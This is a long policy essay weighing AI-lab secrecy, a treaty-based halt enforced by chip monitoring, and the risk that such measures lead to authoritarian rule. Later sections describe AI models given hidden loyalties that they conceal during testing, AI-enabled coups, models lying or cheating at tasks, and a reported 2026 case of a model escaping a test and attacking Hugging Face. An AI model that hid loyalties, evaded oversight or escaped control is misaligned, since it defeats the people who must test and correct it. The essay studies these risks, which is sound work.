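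Commercial and security motives are easier to tell apart when they conflict. Hiding research from competitors is good for business, but strict internal security costs money and slows everyone down. NDTV carries a Reuters report in which five people familiar with OpenAI said staff had warned for years about lax controls. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One of the five people said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. If the staff are right, commercial competition explains the earlier secrecy better than fear of foreign spies does.

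### What isolation means in practice

Aschenbrenner proposes much stricter conditions than any of these. Researchers would need security clearances, so officials would look into their backgrounds and personal lives and keep testing their integrity afterwards. They would work in compartments, so someone who improved the training data might not know how the model worked. Their offices would be SCIFs, the sealed rooms where US officials read classified documents. The data centres would have no connection to the internet, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran.

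He also wants constant monitoring of staff and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". This could mean leaving the building, the job or the country. A researcher who can't change jobs has little bargaining power and may find it hard to object to how the project is run.

In the Financial Times in April 2023, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth suggested an "island" for developing what he called God-like AI. The UK government chose him to lead its AI taskforce shortly afterwards. Under his plan, developers would have to work inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Trying to build such AI anywhere else would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only after proving them safe. Hogarth wanted to slow the AI race, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win it, but researchers would work in much the same conditions under both plans.

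No company has gone this far, but companies have adopted parts of the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI introduced fingerprint scans, kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and let employees discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it, a practice known as "information tenting". City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the restrictions on sharing information between teams frustrated some staff and slowed their work. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of a cross-industry group of about 40 people said the group aimed to make it possible for US laboratories to reach the highest level of security within three years.

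OpenAI's compartmentalization was incomplete. Employees with access to its shared code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI says that its most sensitive projects are kept in separate, restricted systems and that the shared code doesn't include model weights, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026). In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. His lawyer called the allegations out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

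The people a company suspects may include its own safety researchers. OpenAI recently asked three of them to unlock their personal phones, and fired them a week later. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, in this case about the internal designs of its models. Mint reports in *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that the three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, partly because the information in dispute is secret.

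China has gone further in restricting AI researchers' travel. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority or employer.

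Four months later, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the ministry did not respond to requests for comment. Under separate, public border rules that took effect on 15 September, officials may stop citizens from leaving if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the rules were not aimed at ordinary travellers.

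Beijing's reported aim was to keep technology and talent from the United States, not to prevent an AI disaster. The controls do not fully achieve even that. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes founders who still move to Singapore, but more discreetly, and some who start their companies there so the rules never apply to them. The Straits Times report also suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

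### How much time secrecy buys

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on forecasts. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) compare those forecasts with what happened. Harris and Edison both used AI for much of their research, so their grades deserve some caution. They agree that he got much of the technology right. Spending on data centres exceeded his forecast, and models broadly met his expectations on benchmarks. Harris also credits him with predicting fiercer competition between the United States and China and continued poor security at the laboratories.

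Other forecasts missed or remain open. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest figure Harris found in March was $60 billion. By June there was no government project of the kind he described, though his deadline for it was 2027 or 2028.

He was most clearly wrong about how long American companies could keep their lead. He expected them to pull years ahead if they protected their methods, and he expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fall behind. But in June 2026 Edison put the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max about three to six months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. One reader of Edison's review thought open models were still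 far behind, and the size of the gap does depend on which abilities one measures.

OpenAI's o1 shows how short a lead can be even when a company tries to protect it. OpenAI developed the model, which worked through problems step by step before answering, under the tenting rules and released it in late 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a rival model of the same kind, in January 2025. The secret lasted longer than those dates suggest, because OpenAI had worked on the idea for some time before the release, but it did not last for years.

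Supporters of secrecy can answer that the lead is short because security is bad. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets. He had pasted code into the Notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files. Aschenbrenner cites this method from the indictment to show how little effort the theft took.

However, a guarded site wouldn't stop rivals from catching up by means other than theft. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anyone who can buy access to a model can attempt this, so to prevent it a company would have to stop selling its best models and lose the income that pays for its research. Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries, and Edison cites Epoch AI's judgement that parts of DeepSeek's design were real advances. The public evidence doesn't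 show how much of the catching up came from theft, distillation or original work, so it is unclear how much strict security would extend the lead.

Edison concludes that locking down the laboratories "buys time, not denial". Aschenbrenner's safety argument requires only time, and a few extra months could matter a great deal just before superintelligence. But security also slows research. If it slowed a laboratory by 10%, the laboratory would lose a little over a month of progress each year, which is worth accepting to protect a six-month lead. If it slowed the laboratory by half, the lead would be gone after a year even if nobody stole anything. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would slow research "a lot", including safety research.

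### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that perfect secrecy could be even more dangerous. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the race: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about survival. That advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence could stop a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

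An American project would then face a dilemma. If foreign spies could get in, China would keep pace and the secrecy would have failed. If they couldn't, China would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent, and would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Strict security would make an attack easier, because it would probably concentrate the work in a few places.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons why China might not act against a US project to build superintelligence. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay hidden, but its power use, construction and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but this would require a race so close that it left no time for safety work.

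They also question whether a winner would have that time. If AI improved gradually, rivals could copy it or intervene, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore depends on a sudden leap in ability, which would leave developers the least time to learn to control the system. Even if they did control it, whoever ran the project would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too.

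The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because spies might learn enough to reassure their government without learning enough to copy the system, and a government might hesitate to start a war over a forecast. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it, although a Chinese bomb did not threaten to disarm the United States. But war could also start without a planned strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which takes up Katzke and Futerman's argument, warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

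Aschenbrenner thinks the race will happen whether or not anyone wants it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that describing AI as a national struggle makes the struggle more likely. This would be a serious problem if each side raced mainly because it expected the other to, as Katzke and Futerman think is the case. They call this a trust dilemma. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state would therefore rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

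With these numbers, holding back can be the better choice even when a state has very little trust in the other side. If the other side holds back with probability q, a state can expect 10q points from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine. But this threshold depends on the score for being the only one to hold back. If that score were −50 instead of 0, each state would need to be about 86% sure that the other would hold back. Aschenbrenner fears complete domination by a rival, so he would choose a number like −50.

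Katzke and Futerman reply that racing could end in war or a loss of control, which makes it nearly as bad as being left behind. They also think governments could be fairly sure that others weren't racing, because a project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide.

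## The case for an enforced halt with monitoring of chips and research

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) say they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". On their view, guarding the laboratory that builds it would do little good, and it matters little which country wins the race.

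MIRI's policy researchers have turned that conclusion into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a moratorium on dangerous AI development in treaty form.

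Developers don't write a model's goals, and they can't determine them afterwards by inspecting the weights. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users or cheat at tasks despite their developers' efforts, and they doubt that the same companies could control something far more intelligent. These failures show that present methods are unreliable. They don't show that superintelligence would kill everyone, but the case for a halt doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty that it would. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, because governments already impose strict precautions on nuclear plants against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

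### Why a ban needs inspectors

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A promise to stop wouldn't reassure either government, since each would suspect the other of hiding chips.

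The halt would also have to come before anyone trained a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models, at about one terabyte, fit on a portable hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it.

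Barnett admits that nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. But this argument would support acting early in any year, whatever the evidence. It is more persuasive for precautions that impose small burdens than for those that impose large ones. The steps he wants now impose fairly small burdens: tracking chips, keeping chip factories in few countries, developing monitoring devices and making companies report what their models can do.

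### Limits on training and chips

The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 would cover further training of existing models, many of which took more than 10^24 FLOP to train originally. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

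These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and chose cautious ones because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

Under the hardware rule, anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Running continuously, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

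Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all the larger clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much more data traffic than running a finished model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Methods for verifying a chip's use without exposing the owner's secrets are still immature.

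New chips would be fairly easy to follow, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. By their figures, 1,000 H100s, or 1% of the lower estimate, could reach the prohibited level in 12 days.

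The draft is also inconsistent about how quickly governments could find the smaller clusters. Its main text gives them 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, but a timetable in the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100. One illegal run at 10^24 FLOP would probably not be disastrous, because the draft sets the limit below the level at which its authors expected danger, though that margin shrinks as training methods improve.

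### Watching chips instead of people

In Bostrom's worst cases, a person could cause mass destruction with household materials, so the police would have to watch every household. Nobody can train a frontier model with those. One H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had secretly converted them into data centres, but they would have no reason to search people's houses.

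This advantage lasts only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post whose author speaks only for himself, gives a best guess that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold each year. He puts 80% probability on a figure between twofold and fiftyfold, and acknowledges that his answer might change from day to day.

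Suppose that the tenfold guess is right, and take the level of ability that a developer could reach with 10^24 FLOP on the day the limits took effect. If research continued as before, the same ability would become much easier to reach:

| Years later | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 10^23 | 73 days | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 10^22 | 7 days | 117 days |
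| 3 | 10^21 | 18 hours | 12 days |

After two years, anyone with 16 unregistered chips could train the once-prohibited model in a week. To make the run take two years again, governments would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to less than a fifth of one chip, which would cover some home computers. Reaching the same point would take a little over four years if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the figure Scher and colleagues use, and about 14 months if it improved fiftyfold. Better chips would shorten these times further, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either be broad from the start or keep expanding.

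MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a rate even higher than fiftyfold. It reached its figure by averaging trends at several levels of ability, using subjectively chosen weights. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much computation for what they could do that almost any later model would look efficient by comparison.

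The table may also overstate what small clusters could achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest gains came from a few innovations that help big training runs much more than small ones. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about 6 times as efficient in a tiny experiment and 26 times in one 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, someone with 16 chips would benefit less than the table suggests, and a limit on large runs would slow the discovery of better methods. But these experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), however, finds that only very tight limits would slow research dramatically, and recommends combining limits with other measures, such as laws.

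Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the original computation, and that letting a model work for longer on each problem takes no extra training. The draft treaty covers adaptation only partly. For example, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and adapting it with 1% of that would be legal with the inspectors' permission.

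The draft lets people run existing models indefinitely. In August 2025 it said these models couldn't do much to advance AI research. A year later Barnett still considered existing models safe enough to run, but he warned that companies were racing to automate AI research. If they succeed before a halt begins, limits on training won't be enough.

### Banned research and watched researchers

Scher and colleagues would rather stop research that could make home computers dangerous than have governments monitor those computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training across many sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. For the most dangerous work, it also bans funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or industrial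 robots, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

Each country would have an agency that kept in contact with researchers in related fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted subjects, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on an entirely new approach undetected.

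The most obvious objection is that governments would decide what scientists may study and say. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips would fail without such restrictions. They also cite precedents. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, partly because the government dropped its case against the magazine that published Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The United States also used arms-export rules to restrict private work on encryption until 1996.

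The authors acknowledge such precedents show that governments can adopt a measure, but not that it works. Controls on encryption, which did not last, are the closer comparison, because much of the expertise in AI is also in private hands.

The ban would also be hard to keep as narrow as intended. A technique that helps a medical model learn from less data might do the same for a general one, and officials would have to decide which purpose mattered. If Epoch AI's author is right that much of the recent progress came from better training data, officials would have to supervise people who clean and select data, which many businesses do for harmless reasons. Scher and colleagues suspect that their definition of AI is too broad and would need refining to exclude spellcheckers.

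### Informants, inspections and force

A government could still hide a project on a military base, so the draft encourages insiders to report violations. It protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and promises them asylum abroad. It doesn't offer them money, because some governments might see this as paying their citizens to betray them.

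If there were credible evidence of cheating, inspectors could demand access to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would first have to agree unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by encouraging both countries to use their own spies and satellites, and by giving them everything the inspectors learn.

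Countries that refused to join would face restrictions on buying chips and, if they pursued superintelligence, economic sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage those countries' computers, seize their chips or bomb their data centres. The draft requires such attacks to be proportionate and forbids using them to take territory. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

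Treaty members would promise not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression, but countries outside the treaty would not have made that promise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. Barnett replies that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI development would probably be willing to stop other people's. That is plausible if the other country is weak, but much less so if it could respond with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues also concede that an authoritarian government could abuse some of these powers, though they think the present race is more likely to end in tyranny.

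### A permanent ban or a way to slow down

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that humanity may need a permanent ban on advanced AI research. They worry that ordinary safety work could make a ban less likely by preventing the small accidents that would alarm the public. They suggest letting such accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, accept the goal but object to this strategy. They doubt that it is permissible to let people be harmed for an uncertain future benefit. A small accident might also look like a fixable fault, and a system clever enough to be dangerous might behave well until it was too late to stop it. They propose using anger about job losses instead, since unions could organise across borders in a way that a small group of AI safety experts can't.

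They also argue that the ban should cover research as well as use. If governments banned only the use of advanced AI, investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end. The systems would grow more powerful and more tempting to use, and releasing them suddenly would be more dangerous than adopting them gradually.

Sterri and Skjelbred's own strategy has a similar moral problem, because it may require faster automation in the short run so that workers become angry enough to act. They admit that mass unemployment could lead to authoritarian rule or war. Some safety advocates would have to encourage automation while others organised the workers it hurt, and the plan might collapse if the public found out. This would be a bad way to earn the public trust that a decades-long ban needs.

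Sterri and Skjelbred don't insist that a ban be permanent. They include temporary moratoria, and would prefer safe AI to a permanent ban if researchers found a reliable way to control it. Scher and colleagues would also lift their halt eventually, for instance after safety researchers had built up a record of success over several years.

The 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* makes a milder request, for tools to slow AI development deliberately. People can want such tools without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Barnett and Scher likewise separate the ability to stop AI development, which they call an "Off Switch", from the decision to use it. They think even people who doubt the danger should want that ability.

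Slowing down would require many of the same measures as stopping. Barnett argues that a government can't reliably slow or steer AI development unless it can see what large clusters are doing, and that countries won't hold back for long unless they can check on their rivals. The main exception is the ban on research, which he thinks would probably be needed only if the restraint lasted more than a few months.

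## The case that such measures lead to permanent authoritarian rule

Enforcing a halt on AI development, or confining it to one secret laboratory, would require giving somebody the power to decide who else may build advanced AI. Critics fear that this power would lead to permanent authoritarian rule, even if the people who first asked for it were sincere.

Critics of these measures describe a sequence of steps. A government declares that AI threatens survival and sets aside its normal rules. A few people gain control of the most capable systems, and secrecy stops outsiders from seeing how they use them. These rulers then replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders, with AI. Finally, they use AI to stop anyone else from building a rival system. Governments have often set aside normal rules in response to other dangers. Nobody has taken the last two steps, so the evidence for them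 comes from theory and from older dictatorships that lacked the technology.

### Declaring an emergency

Political scientists call the first step securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Somebody with authority claims that a threat could destroy something people value, such as their country, and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. This attempt is called a "securitising move". It succeeds if its audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim and tolerates measures that would normally break the rules.

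Securitisation theory describes how people get permission for emergency measures, whether or not the threat is real. A general who correctly warns of an invasion also makes a securitising move, so fitting the pattern doesn't count against a warning about AI. But Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because urgency makes it harder to debate the remedy.

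The 2023 statement on extinction warned of a threat to human survival but contained no proposal to suspend normal rules. Aschenbrenner's plan to limit researchers' freedom to leave would require that. So a person can accept the warning and still reject the emergency powers.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), uses "securitisation" more loosely, to mean security officials taking control of a technology. He expects the US government's control over AI to tighten a little after each scare. One official adds a restriction for fear that models will be stolen, and another adds one for fear of cyberattacks. When critics object, the officials soften the rules but keep them in force. None of the officials in his account is plotting to seize power, and Leicht thinks many would rather not have the job. He expects much of the AI policy community to applaud each step because the risk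 is real.

One of Leicht's examples only partly supports his argument. He writes that when the administration felt excluded from decisions, it imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market. But the ban was temporary, and officials accepted the model's release after long negotiations about the software that makes it refuse dangerous requests. According to Leicht, developers were still expected to ask before releasing a frontier model, even though no law required them to.

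Secrecy could make that expectation hard to challenge. Leicht argues that once officials classify the evidence about a model, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to make decisions. A critic without a security clearance can't show that the agencies are wrong.

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, takes the argument much further. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times, he warned that constant talk of existential risk could bring a totalitarian world state to power. He suggested that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would win support by promising to stop dangerous science and so save people from Armageddon.

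Thiel's political argument was about how leaders can use fear, and he didn't estimate how often they succeed. Douthat replied that Thiel had invested in AI, military technology and surveillance, and that a leader who used fear this way might well use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel said he didn't think he was doing that. Douthat's reply weakens the idea that the danger comes mainly from people who want to slow technology down, though it doesn't refute the warning itself. Thiel also has a financial interest in lighter regulation of AI.

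A true warning can still be useful to a tyrant, so the remedy matters more than the fear. In a 2008 post on Econlib, an economics site, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that exaggerated fears of disaster could lead people to accept a dangerous world government. One reader replied that people who worried about asteroids were asking for telescopes and computers costing a few tens of millions of dollars. Unlike the High-tech Panopticon, a register of large data centres is closer to those telescopes than to a world government.

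### One project or several

A secret national project would put the most capable AI under the control of far fewer people than a competitive industry does. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) asked whether Western countries should make this change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any mental work as well as a person.

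A single project would have some safety advantages. Spies would have fewer targets, and American companies would no longer be racing each other. Fewer projects might also mean fewer chances of a disaster.

A government project could increase or reduce America's lead over China. If it moved faster, it might get far enough ahead to slow down and still keep its lead. But its existence might persuade China to speed up, which would cancel the gain. A large government project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and so have a smaller lead than the private companies it replaced.

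Hadshar and Davidson worried mainly that a single AI project would concentrate power. When several companies have similar models, a customer refused by one can go to another, and each company has some ability to notice or resist what the others do with their models. A single project removes these checks. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, summarised its conclusion as a tentative guess that centralising would be bad because it would increase the risk of concentrated power. Forethought also called the overall question very unclear and labelled the paper a rough research note.

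Counting projects can be misleading, though, because five companies offer little protection if one government can tell all of them what to do. Leicht thinks the United States is already close to a public-private partnership, since the government needs the AI companies for strategic and economic reasons and the companies depend on its goodwill. A single project could also have several independent bodies in charge of it. Hadshar and Davidson therefore recommended improving whichever arrangement governments choose rather than campaigning for a particular number of projects.

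Several governments could also run a project together, as Forethought explored in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). This would make it harder for one president to use the project against his own citizens. But if the project had no rivals anywhere, a group that gained control of it would face even less resistance than the head of a national project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. That would protect against a takeover by a small group, but it conflicts with the case for restricting dangerous models to very few parties.

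### How AI could make a coup easier

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies, once it can do the work of soldiers, officials and AI researchers. The paper describes three routes to a coup.

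One route to authoritarian rule is for a leader to replace people with AI systems loyal to him personally. If a country's armed forces consisted mostly of drones that obeyed the commander-in-chief, a president who had lost an election could order them to surround the legislature without needing any officer to agree.

Another route is through secret loyalties. Somebody with access to a model's training gives it a secret loyalty, which it conceals during testing. The army and the civil service then adopt the model, and it behaves normally until whoever it serves needs it. If the model helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

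The third is exclusive access, where a few people keep for themselves a model that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The head of an AI company could put thousands of copies to work on a plan without telling any employees. This would be most dangerous if AI had taken over AI research, because a lead of several months might then become an enormous advantage.

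Secrecy does the most to ease the second and third routes. Outsiders can't look for a hidden loyalty in a model they aren't allowed to test, and they can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. Dividing the staff into compartments makes a hidden loyalty even harder to find, since the person who notices something odd in the training data may not know what the model is for. Secrecy matters less on the first route, because a popular leader could openly demand a loyal robot army. Even then, the public would need to know whose orders the robots obey when the president and the courts disagree.

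But guarding the weights helps prevent a coup. Someone plotting one could tamper unnoticed with a poorly guarded model to make it secretly loyal to them, or steal it and run it without safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want strong security as well as more openness about what models can do and how people use them. The two are compatible, because a company can protect its weights and still tell several outside bodies what the model did in tests.

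A fast coup would also leave institutions little time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration in technology to invention continuing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, the government might replace an AI system while the legislature was still arranging hearings about it. Slower progress would give courts, journalists and rival politicians more time to notice and object.

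Plotters would also have to trust their AI. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a person who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with aims its makers didn't intend, to take power for itself. The plotter couldn't easily use humans to control the AI while it was overpowering other humans. Leicht points to a real case in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test in 2026 and, without instruction, attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The danger might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and could turn a failed coup into an extinction risk.

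### Why earlier totalitarian regimes ended

Seizing power is easier than keeping it forever. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan studied how a totalitarian government could keep power permanently. He defined totalitarian governments as those that try to transform human behaviour through an all-embracing ideology, terror, and control of the economy and the media. He attributed more than 100 million civilian deaths in the twentieth century to them.

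Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war. Caplan saw no sign that Germans were about to overthrow it, and he thought Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Both were secure in power while millions of their subjects starved, so Caplan rejected the comforting idea that these systems collapsed because they didn't work.

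He thought succession was the real weakness. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and admitted some of Stalin's crimes. In China, Deng Xiaoping gave people more economic freedom after Mao's death, though he kept the dictatorship. The Soviet leadership chose Gorbachev in 1985, and he lost control of his moderate reforms. In each case, the regime changed because someone who no longer shared the founder's aims came to power.

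Foreign countries made this more likely, because senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and some lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out foreign influence, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would learn less from other countries and fall behind them. Eventually its neighbours might be strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves.

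A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better country to envy, and it could stagnate without fear of invasion. Caplan thought that if a few totalitarian states divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, they would also last longer than the twentieth-century regimes did.

Caplan was less worried about surveillance. Better cameras would help the police find dissidents, but the Soviet government after Stalin had kept people in fear by jailing only a few thousand a year. Change came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom cameras wouldn't expose. Caplan feared technologies that could solve the succession problem, such as brain scans that reveal a candidate's true beliefs, genetic selection for obedience, or drugs that keep a dictator alive indefinitely. On this view, a reliable test of loyalty for the few hundred people who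 might one day lead a dictatorship would do more to make it permanent than a camera on every street.

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. He also explained how his estimate would change under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
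| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall for 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

He admitted that these were guesses, and they don't quite fit the rest of his chapter, where he wrote that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means a chance above 50%, and a world government has a 25% chance of ending in lasting totalitarianism, the overall figure should be above 12.5%, not 5%. To keep the 5%, he would have to put the chance of a single world government at no more than about 20%.

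The gap between 0.1% and 25% is also less informative than it looks, because the low figure is close to true by definition. Any world government replaces independent countries, so a totalitarian one could hardly exist in a world that still had as many countries as before. The low figure is therefore little help in judging how dangerous it would be for democracies to merge peacefully, and even less help in judging a treaty that limited AI but left every country with its own government.

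Totalitarian rule might even increase other dangers. Stalin ignored strong evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan noted that people in such regimes are afraid to report bad news. An engineer who found a fault in the ruler's AI might not report it. But Caplan thought totalitarian governments could be effective against dangers they took seriously, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons quickly. He accepted that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action, but doubted that people who claimed this were usually right.

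### How AI could preserve a regime's aims

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, that a regime run by AI might not have a succession problem. They conclude that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursued almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

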